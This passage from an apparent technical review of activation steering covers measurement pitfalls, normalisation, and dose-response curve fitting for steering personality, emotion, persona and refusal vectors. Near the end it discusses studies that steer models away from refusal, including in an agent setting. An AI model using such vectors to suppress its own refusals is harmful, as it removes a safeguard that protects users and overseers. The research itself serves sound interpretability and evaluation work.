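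For extraversion, fine-tuning had strong effects on the questionnaire but weaker ones on the situational test and the style analysis. A steering vector added to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both. Prompts with examples separated extraverts from introverts most clearly in the style analysis, but on the situational test nearly every answer received 5 out of 5, which left no room to detect a stronger effect. Results differed even more between measures when the researchers steered emotions. With one vector added to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion in 73% of free texts, but the model chose that emotion in under 2% of multiple-choice reports about its own mood.

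High baselines also limited what the tests could show. The unsteered models were already very agreeable, which left little room to make them more so. Openness seemed to be near its ceiling in the style analysis, perhaps because the models' ordinary prose is already abstract and exploratory. The agreeableness vector and the questionnaire may also have captured different things. The vector made the models' tone warmer but didn't consistently produce the considerate commitments that the questionnaire counts as agreeable.

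A test can also favour a particular kind of vector. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared six ways of making personality vectors in 14 models. The best method produced the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons on situational tests but only 47.3% on the questionnaire. That method made its vectors from activations recorded while the model produced statements typical of a trait, and the classifier that scored the situational answers was trained on the same statements. Part of its advantage on those tests may therefore come from this overlap.

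### Separating a trait from a tendency to agree

Questionnaires have a further weakness, acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a tendency to endorse a statement whatever its content. The paper cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in human surveys. To detect it, psychologists mix forward-keyed statements, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed ones, where agreeing indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they recode a reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6.

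Suppose a steering vector makes a model agree one point more with everything. The score on forward-keyed statements rises by one point, and the recoded score on reverse-keyed statements falls by one. On a balanced questionnaire, these changes cancel out. With eight forward-keyed statements and two reverse-keyed ones, the trait score rises by 0.6, although the trait hasn't changed.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two effects with simple arithmetic. Let F be the average answer to forward-keyed statements and R the average answer to reverse-keyed ones before recoding. If the bias adds the same amount to both, then on a scale with a midpoint of 3

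trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

The half-difference cancels the bias, and the half-sum cancels the trait. The same calculation works for changes caused by steering. In this invented example, the push shifts the trait by 0.5 in either direction, but it also makes the model slightly more agreeable to any statement, whichever sign α has:

| Push | Change in F | Change in R | Change in trait | Change in bias |
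|---|---|---|---|---|
| +α | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| −α | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements would make the positive push look four times as strong as the negative one. The half-differences show that the trait moved equally far both ways. This correction works only while both kinds of answer have room to change. If F is already close to 5, it can't rise by the full amount of the bias, and some of the bias will be counted in the trait estimate.

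Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk tests to 56 unsteered chat models and compared their answers with people's. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with forward-keyed personality statements agreed less with reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers attribute 81–90% of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, and five gave the same answer to every personality statement. A raw questionnaire score is therefore a poor measure of a steering effect, although these figures describe differences between models and don't show how much of a steering effect is bias.

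A steering vector can plausibly carry such a bias. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared a steering direction with the activation patterns for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts. The direction overlapped almost equally with both (a ratio of 0.94), so steering against it could reduce agreement with facts as well as sycophantic agreement.

The letters that label the answers can also bias the result. Gao and colleagues made vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering shifted the models towards the target meaning by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. With the five other assignments, the shift ranged from 2.18 down to −0.97, so the same vectors worked, did almost nothing or backfired depending on the labels. Averaging over all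 six assignments cancels any preference for a letter and gives a shift of about 1.0. On a different dataset of social judgements, the vectors' effect depended more on meaning than on letters.

### Log-odds at 0% and 100%

Log-odds are infinite when every sampled answer is the same. Blandfort and colleagues avoid this with the Haldane–Anscombe correction, which adds half an answer to each side. If n of N answers show the trait, the corrected log-odds are

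ln[(n + 0.5)/(N − n + 0.5)].

This keeps the result finite, but the value for 100% now depends on how many answers the researcher collected: 2.8 for eight out of eight, and 7.6 for 1,000 out of 1,000. Suppose the baseline is 90%, positive steering raises the rate to 100% and negative steering lowers it to 30%. The change in corrected log-odds is then:

| Answers per condition | Positive push | Negative push |
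|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.20 | −2.61 |
| 100 | +3.15 | −2.99 |
| 1,000 | +5.41 | −3.04 |

If the percentages stay the same, negative steering looks stronger with 10 answers, the two directions look about equal with 100, and positive steering looks stronger with 1,000. The estimate for negative steering soon settles because 30% is far from both 0% and 100%. The estimate for positive steering keeps growing because a longer run of identical answers is compatible with a higher true rate. Here the data give only a lower limit on the effect of positive steering, which is not apparent from a single corrected number.

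### Is log-odds the right scale?

The main argument for using log-odds is that contributions to a model's logits add together. In the idealised model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M is a fixed number for that token, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore changes in proportion to α, whatever the baseline, and reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the change. An asymmetry in percentage points may need no explanation, but an asymmetry in log-odds departs from the idealised model and does need one. Bigelow and colleagues give a similar rule for personas, which assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular.

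Log-odds also show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing its logit by 9.22, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point. If the remaining 1% consists of dangerous answers, this change reduces the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million.

But additivity is only approximate in real networks. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that additivity assumes no normalisation before the output, but most models do normalise there. The paper also argues for looking at probabilities, partly because logit scales differ between models. Even within one model, "log-odds" can mean several things. In Jemley's experiment, negative control had 5.6 times the effect of positive control on the log-odds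 of "good" but only 1.9 times the effect on the log-odds of "bad". The idealised rule applies to the ratio between two words' probabilities, where the factor was 3.3.

Log-odds are not a natural unit of behaviour either. The same change in log-odds alters many answers when the baseline rate is 50% and hardly any when it is 99%, so someone who wants to know how often a steered model will flatter its users needs the rate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It prefers logit differences for exploring a network but accepts that accuracy is, in a sense, what people care about.

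For graded traits, the case for log-odds is weaker still. A rating of 80 out of 100 isn't an 80% probability, and nothing in the way a network computes its answers justifies converting it to log-odds. Blas and colleagues found that personality ratings from 1 to 5 changed roughly linearly with steering strength, up to the strongest setting that kept the text fluent. In 89% of their 130 tests, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation. The middle of an S-shaped curve is also nearly straight, so it is hard to tell a line from a curve over this range.

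## How does the network change a push as it grows?

Xu and colleagues saw log-odds flatten under strong steering. This flattening must happen inside the network, somewhere between the edit and the output.

### From the edit to the output

Each layer after the edit adds an update to the residual stream, and it computes the update from a normalised copy of that stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the step from layer k to layer k + 1 as

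hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + F(hₖ)

where F begins by normalising its input. The added vector αv stays in the running total up to the last layer, although later updates may cancel part of it. Doubling α doubles αv, but it can't double the updates indefinitely, because normalisation keeps their input at a fixed scale. As α grows, αv therefore makes up more and more of the total.

The network then normalises the total again before computing the logits. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a fixed length and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The result depends only on the vector's original direction, so once the vector points almost exactly along v, adding more of v hardly changes the logits.

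The last step, softmax, takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting probabilities add up to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it.

### A toy model of normalisation

A two-dimensional toy model shows how normalisation can treat opposite pushes differently. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model fitted to data. Let v have length 1, let c be the activation's existing component along v, and let r be the length of the remainder, which is perpendicular to v. Steering changes c to c + α and leaves r alone. After rescaling the whole vector to length 1, its component along v is

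n(α) = (c + α)/√(r² + (c + α)²).

With c = r = 1, this component starts at 0.707.

| Size of push | Component after +α | Gain | Component after −α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.125 | 0.447 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.242 | −0.707 | 1.414 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.293 | −1 | 1.707 |

The curve is S-shaped and steepest at α = −c. A negative push first moves the activation towards that steep part, while a positive push moves it towards the flat end. If c were 0, the gains and losses would be equal at every strength.

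The size of the asymmetry depends on the ratio of c to r. With c = 0.1 and r = 1, a push of size 1 gives a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.77, a much milder difference. Small ratios are plausible in real models because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The sign of c is also uncertain, because c is measured from the zero vector. A model that rarely shows a trait could still have a positive component along the trait's vector.

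Normalisation also affects the remainder, which holds the rest of the information about the text. In the example, the remainder's share of the rescaled vector starts at 0.707. It falls to 0.447 at α = +1, but on the negative side it first rises to 1 at α = −1 and doesn't fall to 0.447 until α = −3. Amplifying the trait therefore reduces the share of other information at a much smaller push than suppressing it does.

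### Direction and length

Adding v changes both the direction and the length (or norm) of an activation, and either change might cause the behavioural effect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Aparin and Gaintseva first trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

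When they then steered the models, adding αv and shrinking the result back to the activation's original length gave much the same behaviour and fluency as adding αv alone. In another experiment, they kept the activation's direction fixed and changed only its length. At the strongest setting, where the cosine of the angle between the activation and v was 0.7, a 20% increase in length lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested.

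Direction therefore seems to determine most of the intended effect, while length matters more for fluency. The researchers suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept. Another possibility is that extra length makes the later layers' updates smaller relative to the residual stream, because those layers compute their updates from a normalised copy of the stream.

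If direction is what counts, equal values of α are a poor way to match opposite pushes. In the toy model, α = +1 turns the activation by 18° and α = −1 turns it by 45°. A push of only −0.5 turns it as far as +1 does. Aparin and Gaintseva give a formula for the push that produces a chosen alignment, which in the toy model's notation is

α = r·n/√(1 − n²) − c.

Raising the component from 0.707 to 0.907 takes a push of 1.16, while lowering it to 0.507 takes a push of −0.41. A researcher could use this formula to compare opposite pushes that turn the activation equally far. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't make that comparison, since all their target alignments were positive, from 0.1 to 0.7. They also steered at only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through the network.

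A single α can also turn different activations by different amounts, because their lengths vary. At the steered layer, the length of the last prompt token's activation typically varied by about 8% around its mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by 53% in Gemma-2-9B. The measured response to one value of α is therefore an average over turns of different sizes.

### The limits for very large pushes

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows without limit, a transformer's logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ on the positive side and LN(−v)Wᵀ on the negative side. Neither limit depends on the prompt, so an extremely strong push makes the model predict the same next token whatever the user asked.

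With RMSNorm, LN(−v) is exactly −LN(v), so the limiting logits for positive and negative steering are equal in size and opposite in sign. But the changes from the baseline usually aren't symmetric. Suppose the difference between two answers' logits is 2 without steering, and approaches +6 under positive steering and −6 under negative steering. A very large positive push then raises the difference by about 4, while a very large negative push lowers it by about 8. This asymmetry is already present in the logits, so it doesn't come from the scale used for scoring.

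Softmax also turns mirrored logits into very different probabilities. A large positive α favours the tokens whose logits v raises most, while a large negative α favours those whose logits v lowers most, which may have little in common. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At α = −200, none of the most likely tokens that the researchers tracked was related to the steered concepts.

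### An idealised model without later layers

To study smaller pushes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues simplified the network and its training data. In their setup, every concept is a separate set of tokens, such as lowercase letters or capitals, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all others. The network computes the logits directly from the steered vector, without further layers or normalisation, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match separate sets of tokens.

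In the factor exp(αM), by which steering multiplies each token's probability before rescaling, M is the token's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Tokens of the target concept have positive M, and all others have zero or negative M. A token's probability p changes at the rate

dp/dα = p(M − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α increases, tokens with high M become more common and M̄ rises. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Most tokens therefore rise and then fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout.

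An invented example with three tokens shows both patterns. The first two tokens belong to the target concept.

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 | Target concept | Log-odds of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 97.4% | 2.6% | −3.63 |
| −1 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 92.8% | 7.2% | −2.56 |
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | −1.39 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 25.9% | 50.7% | 49.3% | −0.03 |
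| 2 | 58.9% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 82.8% | 1.57 |

The middle token peaks at about 27%, near α = 1.4, but the concept as a whole keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the target concept always does so in their model, along a reparametrised tanh curve. Since tanh is a rescaled logistic function, the result is equivalent to

p(α) = σ(b + ν(α))

where b is the concept's baseline log-odds and ν(α) is a function that starts at zero and rises with α. This is the earlier logistic formula with ν(α) in place of kα.

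The function ν can be curved. The log-odds between two single tokens always change in proportion to α, but a concept usually covers many tokens. In the table, a push of +2 raises the concept's log-odds by 2.95, while −2 lowers them by 2.24. The slope is the average M inside the concept minus the average outside it. At α = +2, the token with M = 2 dominates the concept and the slope is 1.71, compared with 1.25 at the baseline and 1.04 at α = −2. A concept's log-odds can therefore respond asymmetrically even in a model with no normalisation and no layers after the edit.

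Under the same theory, opposite pushes can both reduce a behaviour. If a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, its probability falls to zero at large α of either sign.

The effect of subtracting a steering vector also depends on the negative examples used to build it. Suppose there are ten concepts, and every token is 100 times as likely after contexts of its own concept as after others. If all the negative examples express the opposite concept, α = +1 multiplies the probabilities of the target's tokens by 100 before rescaling, and α = −1 does the same for the opposite's tokens. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the other nine concepts, α = −1 multiplies the probabilities of each concept's tokens by only about 1.7. Subtracting this vector removes the target concept without putting any particular concept in its place.

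### Cross-entropy

The theory also explains why small pushes in either direction damage a model's predictions equally. A perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. Moving a short distance either way therefore raises the cross-entropy by about

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M across tokens, averaged over contexts.

This symmetry holds only near zero. In the three-token example, pushes of +0.1 and −0.1 raise cross-entropy by nearly the same amount (0.0015 and 0.0014), but a push of +2 raises it by 1.03 and a push of −2 by only 0.30. The target concept is uncommon in the example, so a strong positive push takes probability away from the tokens that usually come next, while a strong negative push mostly suppresses tokens that were already unlikely. The idealised model therefore gives a reason to expect amplifying a rare behaviour to do more damage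 than suppressing it.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including evil, joy, lying and mathematics. Most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. Cross-entropy levelled off at large steering strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

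To measure the probability of a concept, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and the paper describes the prediction as more often true than false. Curves were erratic for steering in early layers and for some harder concepts, such as lying. Results for Llama 2 were also less consistent. In some runs, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept could become more common.

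When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured rate of evil output rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge counting loosely related words, such as "cold" and "sad", as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with examples removed most of this rise.

These tests support the general shape of the curves in real networks, but not every step of the theory. For example, the tokens that dominated at large α were generally the ones with extreme values of M only when the researchers steered the final layer. When they steered an intermediate layer, the layers after it changed which tokens benefited.

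### When both directions damage the output

Steering that damages a model's answers equally in both directions can make a symmetric effect look asymmetric. Suppose that without steering, all of a model's answers are coherent and half of them show a trait. Among coherent answers, steering toward the trait raises that rate to 70% and steering away lowers it to 30%, but steering in either direction also makes a quarter of all answers incoherent. The measured change then depends on how the judge marks the incoherent answers.

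| Mark for incoherent answers | Change with +α (points) | Change with −α (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trait absent | +2.5 | −27.5 |
| Trait present | +27.5 | −2.5 |
| Left out | +20 | −20 |

Counting incoherent answers as lacking the trait hides most of the gain and exaggerates the loss. Counting them as showing it has the opposite effect. Excluding them recovers the true effect here, but it wouldn't if the answers that showed the trait most strongly were also the first to become incoherent.

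Judges differ in how they score broken text. The judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so broken text full of violent words could count as evil. Judges that rate a trait from 0 to 100 may give broken text a lower score. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest strengths. Some formatting and style traits were exceptions and benefited from stronger steering.

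Damage can also come from changes that have nothing to do with the trait. Aparin and Gaintseva turned steered activations sideways, keeping their length and their alignment with v the same. Perplexity rose about equally whichever way they turned them. A steering vector with a sideways component could therefore do similar damage whether one adds or subtracts it.

### Amplifying and suppressing personas

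*Steering at the Source* provides the clearest evidence that damage itself can be asymmetric. The study steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). It tested 200 combinations of system prompt and question per persona, five times each, and used GPT-4.1-mini to rate the trait and the coherence of every answer from 0 to 100. For all six personas in both models, coherence fell sooner and more steeply under amplification than under suppression.

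In one published example of how this affects a trait score, the system prompt had already told Qwen to be humorous, and the question was about recycling.

| Strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

With stronger pushes, the humour score rose by at most 3.3 points, then fell to 32 points below its starting value as the answer turned into repetitions of the word "like". A researcher who looked only at the score for the strongest push would conclude that the humour vector makes the model less humorous.

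The researchers attribute the sharper loss to pushing the model outside its usual range of text. The vector arithmetic supports this when the prompt already asks for the persona. Since v = μ₊ − μ₋, subtracting v from the average persona activation, μ₊, gives μ₋, the average under a neutral prompt, where the model works normally. Adding v instead moves the activation equally far beyond μ₊, into a region the model may never reach in ordinary use. With a neutral prompt, adding v leads to μ₊, and subtracting it leads beyond μ₋. So if distance from familiar activations were the whole explanation, the asymmetry should depend on the prompt.

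The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. The judge's instructions reserved the top coherence score for answers without hallucinations, so amplifying the hallucinating persona would lower that score even if the writing stayed clear. The pattern was different for perplexity, which worsened about equally in both directions in Qwen but worsened more in Llama when the researchers amplified a persona. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent.

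The loss of coherence also depends on where the push enters the network. The researchers found the three attention heads (small parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contributed most to Qwen's personas. With coherence kept at 80 or above, steering the residual stream from a neutral prompt reached an average humour score of at most 17.8, while steering only the three heads reached 60.7. Much of the coherence lost when amplifying humour is therefore avoidable.

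### Why saturation needs an offset or a second effect

Saturation alone doesn't make steering asymmetric, because a curve can flatten equally at both ends. If a behaviour followed tanh(α), the unsteered model would be at the centre of the curve, and pushes of +2 and −2 would both move the behaviour by 0.96. If the behaviour followed tanh(α + 1) instead, the unsteered model would already be at 0.76, so a push of +2 would add only 0.23, while −2 would subtract 1.52.

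The offset may come from the model's baseline log-odds, the existing component c in the toy model, or an unsteered logit difference closer to one limit than the other. In each case, the asymmetry should reverse if a researcher moves the starting point to the other side of the curve's centre. An asymmetry caused by damage needn't reverse, since damage can lower the score on both sides wherever the model starts.

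The curve may also differ between the two sides. Xu and colleagues multiply the linear effect of steering by a decay factor, which is close to 1 for small pushes and shrinks as activations leave their usual range. Their formula lets the decay have a different position and width for each sign, so steering could lose its effect sooner in one direction even when the baseline is 50%.

Another possible cause is the part of a steering vector that is perpendicular to the best steering direction for a given prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that this part can either help to activate the concept or suppress it, depending on which other concepts it contains. One can predict its size from the vector and the best direction, but not whether it will help. Their theory concerns steering towards a concept. The best direction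 towards the opposite concept needn't be the exact reverse, so a perpendicular part that helps when one adds the vector might not hinder equally when one subtracts it.

The tests on eleven models show that responses often saturate, but they don't show why one direction is stronger. An offset, damage or a difference between the two sides could each be the cause, and all three are compatible with an S-shaped curve.

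## What does a full dose-response curve reveal?

A researcher can start to distinguish between an offset, damage and a difference between the two signs by measuring the behaviour at many steering strengths, or doses, and fitting a curve. The three can look alike at one pair of doses but not at others. The method comes from pharmacology, where the dose is an amount of a drug.

### The four-parameter curve

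The standard curve is

M(α) = L + (U − L)/(1 + exp(−k(α − m))).

L is the lower limit, which the score approaches under very strong negative steering, and U is the upper limit. The midpoint m, which pharmacologists call the EC50, is the dose at which the score is halfway between the two limits. The parameter k sets the steepness of the curve, whose slope at the midpoint is k(U − L)/4.

With limits of 0 and 1, this is the earlier logistic formula, with baseline log-odds b = −km. It has the same general shape as the tanh curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. Leaving the limits free matters because a behaviour can level off before it reaches 0% or 100%. In *One Axis, No Brake*, for example, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 96% of its right answers without steering and never more than about 98% with it. If the upper limit were 98.1%, a single curve would allow a loss up to 46 times the gain, so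 the measured ratio of 37 would become possible. The curve still fits poorly, because the three measured losses imply different steepnesses of about 1.6, 1.4 and 1.1.

The unsteered model is at α = 0, which isn't necessarily the midpoint of the curve. The next table uses limits of 0% and 100%, a steepness of 1 and pushes of size 2.

| Midpoint | Baseline | After +2 | Gain (points) | After −2 | Loss (points) |
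|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 11.9% | 38.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 | 1.8% | 10.1 |

Each row describes the same curve, shifted sideways. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the effects are unequal only because of where zero steering falls on it.

### Potency and efficacy

"Steering works better upwards" can mean that a smaller dose is enough, or that a larger change is possible. Pharmacologists call the first property potency and the second efficacy.

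Efficacy and potency can favour opposite directions. In the bottom row of the table, steering can raise the rate by up to 88.1 points but lower it by only 11.9, so efficacy is much greater upwards. Half of the possible rise takes a dose of 2.24, while half of the possible fall takes only 0.76, so by that measure the downward push is about three times as potent.

A larger dose can make up for low potency, as long as the text stays coherent, but it doesn't help once the behaviour has levelled off.

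### Rival curves

The four-parameter curve has only one steepness, so it can't represent a model that responds more strongly to one sign than to the other. A simple extension gives each side its own:

M(α) = L + (U − L)·σ(b + k₊α) for α ≥ 0

with k₋ in place of k₊ when α is negative. If k₊ and k₋ are equal, this is the original curve again.

Measurements at one pair of doses aren't enough to distinguish these models. Suppose the model with separate slopes has limits of 0% and 100%, a baseline of 50%, k₊ = 0.5 and k₋ = 1. A dose of +2 raises the rate to 73.1%, and −2 lowers it to 11.9%. A four-parameter curve with a single steepness of 1.16 and an upper limit of 77% passes through the same three points. At a dose of +4, the model with separate slopes predicts 88% and the single-steepness curve predicts 77%, so one more measurement would distinguish a weak response to positive doses from a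 low upper limit.

Both of these curves keep rising. If strong steering damages the output, the score may turn back, and a curve that allows this is

M(α) = L + (U − L)·σ(b + kα − cα²).

If the effect of steering at strength α is modelled as kα − cα², with k and c positive, it peaks at α = k/(2c) and then falls. The squared term is the same for positive and negative α, so it describes general damage from steering in either direction. Xu and colleagues' decay factor is more flexible because it can differ between the two directions.

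A curve with more parameters nearly always fits the data more closely. Researchers therefore compare fits with a measure such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra parameter, or test how well each curve predicts the response at doses left out of the fit.

### What a single slope leaves out

The steerability score of Tan and colleagues, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also uses, summarises a whole sweep with the slope of one straight line. For their seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, the slope is

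S = Σ αM(α) / 7

where the sum runs over the seven strengths and the even part of the response cancels out. Here are four invented models whose response is a straight line on each side of zero:

| Response | Change at −1.5 | Change at +1.5 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | −3 | +3 | 2 |
| Only negative steering works | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| Only positive steering works | 0 | +6 | 2 |
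| Both signs lower the score | −6 | −6 | 0 |

The top three models in the table have the same score, although two of them respond to steering in only one direction. The bottom model looks unsteerable, although steering changes its behaviour as much as it changes any other model's. Fitting one line to the results at negative strengths and another to those at positive strengths, with both passing through the baseline, would distinguish all four models without any new data.

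Tan and colleagues also define relative steerability, the ratio of two slopes, to measure how well a vector made with one prompt works with another. This ratio has the same limitation. A slope also combines potency with efficacy, since doubling either k or U − L doubles the slope at the midpoint.

None of this makes the score a poor way to rank datasets, which was its intended use. It uses logit differences partly because these tend to be more linear than probabilities, and other ranges of strengths gave similar trends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also measures the average change in logit difference and the share of questions that move the wrong way, but both describe steering at +1 by default, so they don't show the effect of steering at −1.

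### How to run a sweep

Several useful rules come from Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, a study of steering vectors for refusal, the tendency to decline a request. Adapted to a comparison of opposite signs, the procedure is:

1. Choose strengths in matched pairs, +α and −α, and measure the unsteered model in the same run.
2. Run a cheap pilot to find where the behaviour changes, then place the main doses around that point. Pinto requires at least five doses, the largest at least four times the smallest, with the midpoint between them.
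3. Use the same items at every dose and for both signs. Include items on which the unsteered model has room to move both ways.
4. At every dose, also add several random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If they change the behaviour as much, the effect isn't specific to the trait.
5. Score coherence separately from the trait, and keep the incoherent answers in the records.
6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling items (the bootstrap). Draw a random set of items with replacement, keep each item's answers at all doses together, recalculate the asymmetry, and repeat thousands of times.
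7. Fit the rival curves as well as the four-parameter one, and report whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

The rule about doses is hard to meet. Pinto searched almost 350,000 outputs from an earlier experiment for data good enough to fit a curve to. Of the 25 combinations of model, layer and type of steering that had doses in both of the settings Pinto wanted to compare, only one met the rule in both. One combination that narrowly failed, using Llama-3.1-8B, had a response rate of 72% at a dose of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The rate fell to zero between 4 and 8, so the larger doses gave no information about the midpoint.

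Pinto used random vectors as a check and didn't subtract their effect before fitting the curves. This choice can matter, because subtracting the effect changed the sign or statistical status of the result in three of eight cases.

Pairing each item's answers at two doses usually makes the comparison between those doses more precise, because differences between items cancel. Pinto points out that pairing doesn't make the difference between two fitted midpoints more precise in this way. A study can therefore establish that +α has a larger effect than −α without locating either curve very precisely.

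### One vector in two settings

Pinto's experiment shows that a comparison at one dose can mislead, although it compares two settings rather than positive and negative steering. Pinto made refusal vectors from ordinary chat prompts and applied them in chat and in an agent setting, where the same request came in the ReAct format. In that format, the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before it answers.

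The first version of the paper divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. For Qwen2.5-7B at a dose of 16, a vector that lowers refusal had 1.45 times as much effect in the agent setting as in chat. Across six models, the ratio ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, with most of the ratios combining several doses.

The revised version covers wider ranges of doses in eight cells across six models. Each cell is one model steered either towards or away from refusal. Pinto scored the ratio in five of the cells, and in all five it was below 1 at some doses and above 1 at others. In one model it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, so the vector seems to have lost 93% of its effect at one dose and gained 11% at another.

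A sideways shift is enough to produce such a crossing. In this invented example, both settings have limits of 0% and 100% and a steepness of 1, but the midpoint is 6 in chat and 4 in the agent setting.

| Dose | Effect in chat (points) | Effect in agent (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 26.6 | 71.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 96.4 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 0.99 |

At small doses only the agent curve has begun to rise, so the ratio is large. At large doses both curves are near 100%, and the ratio is just below 1 because the agent's slightly higher baseline makes its effect slightly smaller. If the curve shifted the other way, the ratio would start far below 1 and end just above it. In 9 of 80 comparisons, Pinto also found doses at which cells with opposite midpoint shifts had overlapping ratios, so one ratio can't establish which way the curve moved.

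Pinto therefore compared midpoints. A negative number in this table means the vector reached its midpoint at a smaller dose in the agent setting.

| Model | Steering | Change in midpoint, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Towards refusal | +0.8 to +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Towards refusal | −1.3 to +0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Away from refusal | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Away from refusal | −15.8 to −4.6 |
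| Qwen2.5-7B | Towards refusal | −13.7 to −10.9 |

The midpoints moved in both directions. Dose units differ between models, so we can't conclude that the shift was ten times larger in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama. To compare models, Pinto uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two midpoints, which doesn't depend on the unit.

The evidence for an upward shift comes from Llama alone. The shift's sign doesn't depend on fitting a curve, but its size is uncertain, and the interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. If the shift is real, it counts against one simple explanation, that longer agent prompts produce longer activation vectors and so dilute every push, because that would move all the midpoints in the same direction.

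The fitted curve is only an approximation. Changing the type of S-shaped curve altered some midpoint shifts by a factor of up to three, and the four-parameter curve had the best AIC in only one of five cells. Pinto also rejected the idea that the agent curve is an exact copy of the chat curve moved sideways. A sideways shift still fitted better than a vertical stretch in all five cells when the two models had the same number of parameters, but in two of those cells it no longer did when the highest doses were excluded.

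The chat prompt also contained an instruction favouring compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, and the same α applied to more positions in the agent setting. Matching those positions removed less than half of the shift and did not change its sign.

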